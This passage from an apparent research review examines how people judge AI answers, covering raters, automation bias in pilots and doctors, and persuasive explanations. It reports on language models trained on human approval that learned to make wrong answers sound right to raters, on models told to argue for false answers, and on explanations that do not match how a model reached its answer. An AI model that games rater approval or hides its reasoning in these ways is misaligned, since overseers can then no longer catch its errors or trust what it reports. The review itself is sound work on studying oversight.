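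| Task and reward | Raters' errors before training | Raters' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on those from before training, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often.

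In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the reading questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never received the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to give correct answers, so it can get more reward only by making its answers sound correct.

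Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original study's first author defended cutting the stories because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways of checking an argument.

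Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun that task. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The raters' mistakes in the table are real, and they show that people with little time to check can become worse judges of a model after training has rewarded it for sounding right. But the table is a poor guide to how large the effect is in ordinary training, where a model can often win more approval by being right.

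### Length and assertiveness in newer ratings

Other studies examine which features of an answer win approval. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and that both reward models and automatic judges favour longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions and found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. Preference was also associated with lower scores on the criteria that matter most for patients' safety.

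The preference for length isn't always strong. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected. Raters may also rely more on surface features when the work is hard. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small and largely qualitative study, observed that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

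Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models rank one another's medical answers. Answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places better for single questions, and between 1.7 and 3 places better in conversations. The comparison controlled for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation, but it didn't rule out that the longer answers were better.

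*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to isolate a bias toward longer answers. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, but the human judges picked it only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better by giving length more weight. The researchers then made new versions in which the weaker answer was longer and asked some of the same judges to compare them again. This couldn't isolate a bias either, because rewriting an answer to a set length may change its quality.

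Developers can also overcorrect a reward model's preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found some length bias in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured long answers, but some newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, could score a short wrong answer above a correct one. If developers use such a reward model to train a chatbot, its users may instead learn to mistake brevity for competence.

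### How explanations change belief

Steyvers and colleagues measured how a language model's wording affects people's belief in its answers. They had 301 English-speaking adults in the United States each judge 40 answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

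In the first experiment, 122 participants saw explanations in the models' ordinary style. The table compares their judgments with the models' confidence. Its last column gives the results when an explanation's wording matched that confidence.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibration error (lower is better)* | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
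| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| *AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect)* | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration errors came mostly from believing the models too much. With GPT-4o's trivia answers, readers were almost as well calibrated as the model, but they were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50% were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on that subject.

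The second experiment varied the explanations. Its 179 participants read answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The shortest answers gave no reasons, just a sentence of about nine words such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

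Participants believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Processing fluency can't easily explain why they believed longer text more, because 115 words take more effort to read than nine. It seems more likely that they applied what they had learned about people, that someone who can explain an answer at length probably knows the subject.

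Confident or hedged wording also had a strong effect. Steyvers and colleagues spread the nine styles evenly over the questions, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Participants still believed the hedged answers less. This was reasonable, because "I am not sure" is usually informative when a person says it. But it also means that a developer can raise or lower people's belief in a system by changing its tone, without changing its accuracy.

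Steyvers and colleagues then tested the effect of matching the tone to the model's own confidence by reanalyzing only the judgments from the second experiment where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "I am not sure" when the model gave its answer a probability of up to 65%, "I am somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "I am sure" above that. For all three models, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers with these explanations than with ordinary ones, though the models' own probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did.

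The figures for matched wording are somewhat inflated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations in the three tones, gave similar results. But no participant used a system whose tone consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on its hedges more, or stop noticing them.

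Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording didn't improve their answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. The matched wording gave them a better idea of when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to find the right answer. An overseer with the same doubt could make better use of it by ordering a scan or asking a colleague.

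Steyvers and colleagues give two possible reasons why a model sounds surer than its own probabilities warrant. Raters may prefer long and detailed explanations, so that training on their preferences makes explanations too convincing. A simpler possibility is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is text that supports it. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

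### Whether polish still carries information

The illustrative figures of 98% and 97% are based on the assumption that polish is almost no evidence of whether a language model is right. None of these studies measured the two percentages for a current model. A researcher could measure them by having people rate the polish of a few thousand answers without knowing which were correct, then comparing the ratings of right and wrong answers.

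The available evidence suggests that the prose does little to help readers judge whether AI output is correct. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants judged answers about as well with nine words of text as with 115, so the little they could tell probably came from the question and the answer themselves. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that readers who had only fluent text did not reliably tell fabricated summaries from true ones.

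An answer can contain signs of its quality even when readers miss them. Length was very informative in *JudgmentBench*, if only because of how the researchers had constructed the answers. It may also be informative in practice when a good answer needs a lot of analysis. Wen and colleagues' raters were harder to mislead when training had rewarded correct answers, so how easily readers can detect a wrong answer depends partly on how developers trained the model.

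Clumsy writing might also be a better sign than polish of whether an answer is right. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's answers are right, and that it writes badly in 2% of its right answers and 3% of its wrong ones. A badly written answer is then only 40% likely to be right, so an overseer has some reason to check it again. But only about one answer in forty would be badly written, and she could learn almost nothing from the polish of the rest.

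## What overseers do when a machine's advice is wrong

How much people believe a fluent answer matters most when the answer is wrong. In the 1990s, long before machines wrote good prose, psychologists found that people often followed faulty machine advice.

### Automation bias before language models

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half of them, the aid announced these events and told them what to press. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and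 map never were.

Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Psychologists call it an *error of omission* when someone misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and an *error of commission* when someone follows a wrong instruction. Students with the aid missed the unannounced events 41% of the time, while students without it missed the same events 3% of the time. Students with the aid also followed the wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the gauges or the map showed that the instructions were wrong.

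The aid still helped overall. Students who used it responded correctly to an average of 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve.

The students didn't overrate the aid either. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. By the definition c − r, that is a credibility deficit of 13 points, yet they followed its advice when the gauges contradicted it. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said the aid relieved them of responsibility for monitoring, with correlations of 0.44 and above. That fits the idea that they had largely stopped watching the gauges.

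Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain such errors in terms of attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so she moves her attention away from whatever the machine is watching. This is often sensible if the machine rarely fails, but she then misses the failures. Errors of commission are a little harder to explain this way, since the machine has pointed her to a particular gauge. Some people follow the instruction without looking, and others look at the reading that contradicts it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that these errors affect experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. In another of Skitka's experiments, adding a second crew member to help monitor made no significant difference to either kind of error.

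The flight aid displayed short notices with no arguments, so people can show automation bias without any fluent text. An experiment in which people accept a chatbot's wrong answer therefore doesn't show that they accepted it because of the prose. Fluent prose may well make the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

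The review's clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine also comes from a study in which the advice contained no prose. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories and showed them a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

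Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, to build up the system's credibility, and then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. A radiologist who began with no idea of the system's reliability and then saw it get ten out of ten right could reasonably expect about 92% accuracy, but its accuracy on the other 40 was 70%. So the radiologists' early experience of the system was misleading. That doesn't excuse them entirely, because each of them also had the mammogram, and the more experienced ones evidently learned more from it.

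These experiments mostly measured what people did, but *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with 50 general practitioners, also measured how confident they were. The doctors diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI findings. Wrong findings cut the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. The doctors seem to have taken the findings as evidence, since lack of attention can't easily explain the extra confidence.

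### A trial with flawed ChatGPT advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a similar test with a language model. All 44 physicians, based in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what such models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

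| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from the researchers' statistical model, and the raw ones are simple subtractions. Both average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the raw gap in first-choice diagnoses on the flawed ones was about 29 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

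Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations cause automation bias even in physicians with AI training. The training may have helped somewhat, but all 44 physicians had received it, so the trial can't show how much. (A later trial by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of reducing the bias.)

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows only the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. Doctors given the same mistaken suggestion by a consultant or a textbook might have erred just as often, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is a good one, because every physician in the trial could get advice from ChatGPT, and the groups differed only in whether some of it was wrong.

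To settle the matter, researchers would need to give one new group of physicians the same flawed text and another the correct text, both attributed to a human colleague of suitable standing. Suppose the planted errors lower performance by 14 points when physicians think the text came from ChatGPT. Zwaan and colleagues are right if the drop is the same when physicians think a colleague wrote it. If the drop is only six points, the other eight are due to the source.

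A group of physicians working without advice would also be useful, because it would show how much of the raw 11.6-point gap comes from good advice raising scores and how much from bad advice lowering them. If physicians working alone scored 75%, most of the gap would be benefit that the second group missed, and the errors would have done little damage. If they scored 84%, nearly all of the gap would be damage from the errors.

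The objection matters less to whether the physicians believed ChatGPT too much. A doctor can give excess credibility to both a program and a consultant, and her patient gets the wrong treatment in either case. But if doctors accept mistakes equally from any source, warning them about AI in particular is unlikely to fix the problem.

Two experiments varied the label on medical advice. In *Do as AI say*, physicians read eight chest X-ray cases with advice that human experts had written, some of it labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate under either label, which supports Zwaan and colleagues. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, by Bruun, White and colleagues,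 clinicians by contrast gave more weight to a prognosis when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician. So doctors don't seem to have one general attitude to machines that could explain the ChatGPT result.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people time to learn how good an adviser was. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard enough that students got about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

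The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false statements if necessary. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and agreed with the participant's original answer in two of them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

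| | Feedback after each conversation? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had been right half the time | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

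The experiments differ in the last question. In the first two, participants were very unsure of the answer, and the adviser was wrong for about half of them. In Experiment 3, it was the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser was always wrong. Experiment 4 used questions that participants felt sure about, whether or not their answers were right.

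When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a good adviser more than a bad one, but they still trusted the bad one too much. In Experiment 1, someone who started with no idea how reliable the adviser was and saw it fail four times in a row should have given it about a one-in-six chance of being right next time. Yet 61% of participants took its answer. They had noticed the failures, because afterwards they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7. They were also very unsure of their own answers, and a poor adviser with an argument may have seemed better than a guess. But there were only two possible answers, so when an adviser was nearly always wrong, participants would have done better to choose the other answer.

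Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to participants' trust. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 is small enough to be due to chance, so it does not show that people prefer a bad adviser. Nobody had told participants which answers were right, and the good and bad advisers agreed with them equally often, so trusting both equally does not mean they ignored their evidence. In the terms used earlier, most of the excess lies in e − r, the distance between the evidence and the truth.

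However, the quality of the arguments did give participants some evidence. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among participants who got no feedback, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. So people often recognized a wrong argument, or at least resisted it, but they didn't go on to distrust the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was bad at the task.

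Experiment 4 compared language models with human advisers. Some participants acted as advisers, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, the participants being advised ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, before either adviser had a record, they ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human's half the time. In most of these experiments, trust in the language model began high, so a good record did little to raise it, but trust fell when participants saw the model fail.

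This bears on the objection to the ChatGPT trial because it shows that wrong information is more persuasive from some sources than from others. In the last conversation, when the adviser argued for a false answer, the language model succeeded 63% of the time and humans 33%. These figures are better to use here than the overall 83% and 65%, which include right answers and cases where the adviser and participant agreed from the start.

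Participants probably weren't deferring to the language model just because they thought it was a machine. The instructions called every adviser "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the language model guessed what it was, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they had an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they were persuaded. However, the advisers wrote differently. The language model's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Even when humans were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

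Experiment 3 also suggests that the arguments made participants more likely to accept wrong answers. Some participants saw only a one-line message stating an answer, under the heading "The LLM Assistant says". When that answer was wrong in the final round, 17% accepted it, compared with 42% after a conversation. The comparison is imperfect because participants with the one-line message also read that it came from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have made some of them less willing to accept it.

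Zwaan and colleagues seem right that people can follow a wrong machine without having any special weakness for machines. But they can't infer that a human source would have done the same damage, because a language model may argue for a wrong answer better than most people could. The ChatGPT trial still lacks a control group advised by humans. Jones and colleagues did test human advisers, but these were strangers with no particular knowledge of physics, and half the time they had to argue against their own answers. A senior doctor with a mistaken diagnosis would be much harder to resist.

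Knowledge gave participants less protection than one might hope. Those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but the adviser persuaded them just as easily. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better. Being right and sure of it also helped: for somebody 90% confident in her answer, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true argument was about 17 points more likely to succeed than a false one, and for somebody 50% confident the difference was about one point. That is little comfort to an overseer, who usually consults the system about things she isn't sure of. (And 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.)

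Participants were also bad at telling why an adviser was wrong. Even those who had watched it fail four times thought it was about as likely to have made an honest mistake as to have been instructed to mislead them. An overseer who mistakes deliberate deception for a series of errors might keep relying on the system for anything it seems good at.

Experiments 1 to 3 used psychology students, no participant earned money for correct answers, and each used the adviser for only one session. A professional who has used one system for a year might do better, or she might do worse if nobody has been telling her when it was wrong.

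### Physicians who had the outcomes in front of them

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments saw the correct answer after every conversation, which is about as clear as feedback can be. Doctors usually see only whether the patient got better. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested 223 physicians with this kind of feedback.

In two experiments, physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, half labeled by an AI system as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug did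 nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

| | Highly sensitive | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| *Drug works equally for all* | | |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Judged effectiveness (correct answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| *Drug does nothing* | | |
| Share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness (correct answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own prescriptions help to explain why they didn't discover that the label was wrong. When the drug worked, they gave it to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so more of those patients recovered. At the average rates of treatment, about 65% of the highly sensitive group would get better, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician with only a rough impression of how each group was doing would therefore have thought the label was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare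 treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, and do the same for untreated patients. But the average physician left only about three patients untreated in the highly sensitive group. She left about thirteen untreated in the other group, and her estimate of the drug's effect there was almost exactly right.

That can't be the full explanation. When the drug did nothing, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover anyway. That should have been enough to raise serious doubts about the drug, but the physicians still rated it as fairly effective. They seem to have given most weight to patients who took the drug and got better, and the highly sensitive group had about twice as many of those patients.

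It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues gave the same task to members of the public without describing the classification as AI, and the participants made the same mistakes. The new experiments had no group that received a human's classification, so they are open to the objection that Zwaan and colleagues raise against the ChatGPT trial. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, didn't follow the labels any more closely than the others did.

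Vinas and colleagues also consider whether the physicians behaved sensibly. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge of it to draw on. Nobody had told them that the system was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of how they started, but a weaker one of their judgments, after 60 patients, of how well the drug had worked.

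### People who trust machines too little

In other experiments, people ignored advice they should have taken. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The model made mistakes, and people judged it more harshly for them than they judged a human for making mistakes.

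*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. When people made an estimate or forecast and then received advice, they moved their answer further towards the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

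The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg and colleagues' participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had. Jones and colleagues observed both patterns with language models. Their participants trusted the language model more than the human adviser at first, but by the last conversation they followed a model that had been right half the time much less than one that had always been right. The same difference in accuracy hardly affected how much they followed human advisers. However, it is reasonable to rely less on an adviser that is wrong half the time, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants gave up on the better forecaster.

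People can also lose confidence in fluent systems after seeing them make mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a tool in 16 clinics in Kenya. A minority of its recommendations were poor, and clinicians said that these made them lose confidence in it. They then ignored many recommendations that would have helped. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, about 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, most strongly among highly trained experts. That figure depends on what each study called aversion, but it is evidence against the idea that professionals accept whatever a machine tells them. The datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed are also evidence against it, because people in them deferred to the AI too seldom.

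People also tend to rate a text lower when it is labelled as AI-made. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, found that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of news headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, found that people judged the same medical advice less reliable if they thought AI had been involved.

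A label that lowers belief equally in true and false text doesn't help people tell the two apart, and it may not change what they do. Someone rating a headline sees only the label and a sentence and loses nothing by being sceptical, whereas an overseer has work to finish and perhaps a page of plausible reasoning in front of her. The radiologists in *Do as AI say* rated AI-labelled advice lower but still made worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong. Skitka's students also thought their aid was less reliable than it was.

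### When belief runs too high and when too low

Credibility excess is most likely when the overseer hasn't seen the system fail, has no firm view of her own and gets a reasoned case for the wrong answer. All three conditions held in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, where nine in ten participants took the answer of an adviser that had been wrong every time. Credibility deficit is most likely when the overseer trusts her own judgment in the field and has seen the system make a mistake she could recognise. The clinicians in Kenya had seen such mistakes, and the professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study trusted their own judgment.

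An overseer can recognise only some of a system's mistakes, probably those in the areas she knows best. She may therefore become too sceptical of its advice in those areas, where she could have checked it, and remain too trusting in areas where she can't. None of these studies tested this directly, but it would explain why experts were the people most averse to algorithms in some experiments and still accepted planted errors in others.

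An experiment's design also determines which mistake it can find. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, far more than those physicians had reason to expect from ChatGPT, and measured the harm from following bad advice. An experiment in which the machine is nearly always right will mostly find people who should have followed its advice. To learn whether doctors believe a particular system too much, researchers would have to test them at the system's actual error rate on their patients and count both the good advice they reject and the bad advice they accept.

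## Explanations that persuade although the answer is wrong

An explanation can make people more likely to believe a wrong answer even if it gives them no real evidence. An argument is evidence for an answer only if a wrong answer would have been harder to argue for, and a language model may be able to argue for a wrong answer almost as easily as for a right one.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, needed explanations for both the right and the wrong answers to twelve two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a supporting paragraph each time. Three of the twelve paragraphs for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. At those rates, a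 paragraph without contradictions is only 1.33 times as common with a right answer as with a wrong one, so it should move a reader from 50% confidence to about 57%. (A model that chooses its own answer may well choose better than a coin would, but the reader gets that benefit from the bare answer.)

### Plausible, faithful and verifiable

An explanation is *plausible* if it reads well and seems to support the answer. It is *faithful* if it reports how the system actually produced the answer, and *verifiable* if it lets the reader check whether the answer is right.

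In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to explain why it was true that the baseball manager Joe Torre led the New York Yankees to four championships and ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. He actually ranks fifth. ChatGPT wrote that, according to Wikipedia, Torre managed the Yankees from 1996 to 2007 and ranks third. The explanation is plausible because it reads as though somebody had looked it up. But it isn't faithful, because ChatGPT defended the claim on the researchers' instructions and not because it had weighed the evidence. Nor is it verifiable, because it only repeats the disputed ranking, with no list of managers to compare.

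Kim and colleagues note that language models' default explanations support the answer but don't necessarily reflect how the model reached it. In their 2026 experiment with radiologists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues also cite research that found explanations unfaithful to a model's decision. Sometimes a reader can see the mismatch. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York. ChatGPT replied that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, that he is buried in the Bronx, and that the claim was false. Those facts support the claim, so ChatGPT can't have soundly inferred "false" from them.

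An overseer judging a single answer may not need an explanation that faithfully describes how the model reached it. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the answer is right either way. Faithfulness matters more when she uses the explanation to predict what the system will do next. Suppose a lending program's explanation for rejecting an applicant cites his low income, but the program actually responded to his postcode. An overseer who believes the explanation will expect the program to treat a rich applicant from the same street fairly. Searching a model's stated reasoning for signs of cheating will also reveal little if the model can cheat without mentioning it.

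### People who read explanations of wrong answers

In early studies, explanations seemed to make people better at working with AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies would have done even better alone. In one study, people detected deceptive reviews with 75% accuracy when an AI explained its answers, much better than they did on their own, but the AI alone reached 87%. The explanations might have helped only by persuading people to defer to the AI.

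Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced it scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. For the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In signal-detection terms, the explanations mostly changed how readily people accepted the AI's answers, not how well they told right answers from wrong ones. A human researcher wrote the explanations for the admission questions, so the effect doesn't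 require machine-written prose.

Si and colleagues compared ChatGPT's explanations with the material a search engine might return. Eighty online workers, in groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that players of a game had written to fool other people. One group had no help, one saw ten passages from Wikipedia, one saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and one saw both. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

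| Help given | Readers' accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Readers' accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, readers of explanations scored 74% and readers of passages 73%, and explanations saved a minute and a half per claim. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than a coin. The groups were small, so the drop from 49% to 35% is of borderline significance, though the gap between explanations and passages is somewhat firmer. (The fifth group saw arguments for both sides, and scored 56% when ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong but only 73% when it was right.)

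If these rates held for other models, people reading explanations would be more accurate on average than people reading passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people reading explanations would score 84%, compared with 78% for people reading passages. But those reading explanations would catch only 35% of the model's errors, compared with 54% for those reading passages. An organisation that measured only average accuracy would see the higher score and could easily miss that people were catching fewer errors.

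Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with newer text, mostly from ChatGPT-4o. Each of 308 participants answered eight questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, but participants weren't told this. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
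|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Without explanations or sources, wrong answers won more agreement than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the error, from 65% to 28%.

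Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The sources were real and seemed accurate, so people often still believed the wrong answer after looking at good evidence. In both experiments, people with material to check did worse on wrong answers if they also had an explanation, although the difference in Si and colleagues' study could be due to chance.

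Some readers notice a bad explanation. Theta's paragraph claiming that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share slightly less than half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted its own answer like this, compared with 83% when it didn't. Only three questions had such contradictions, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

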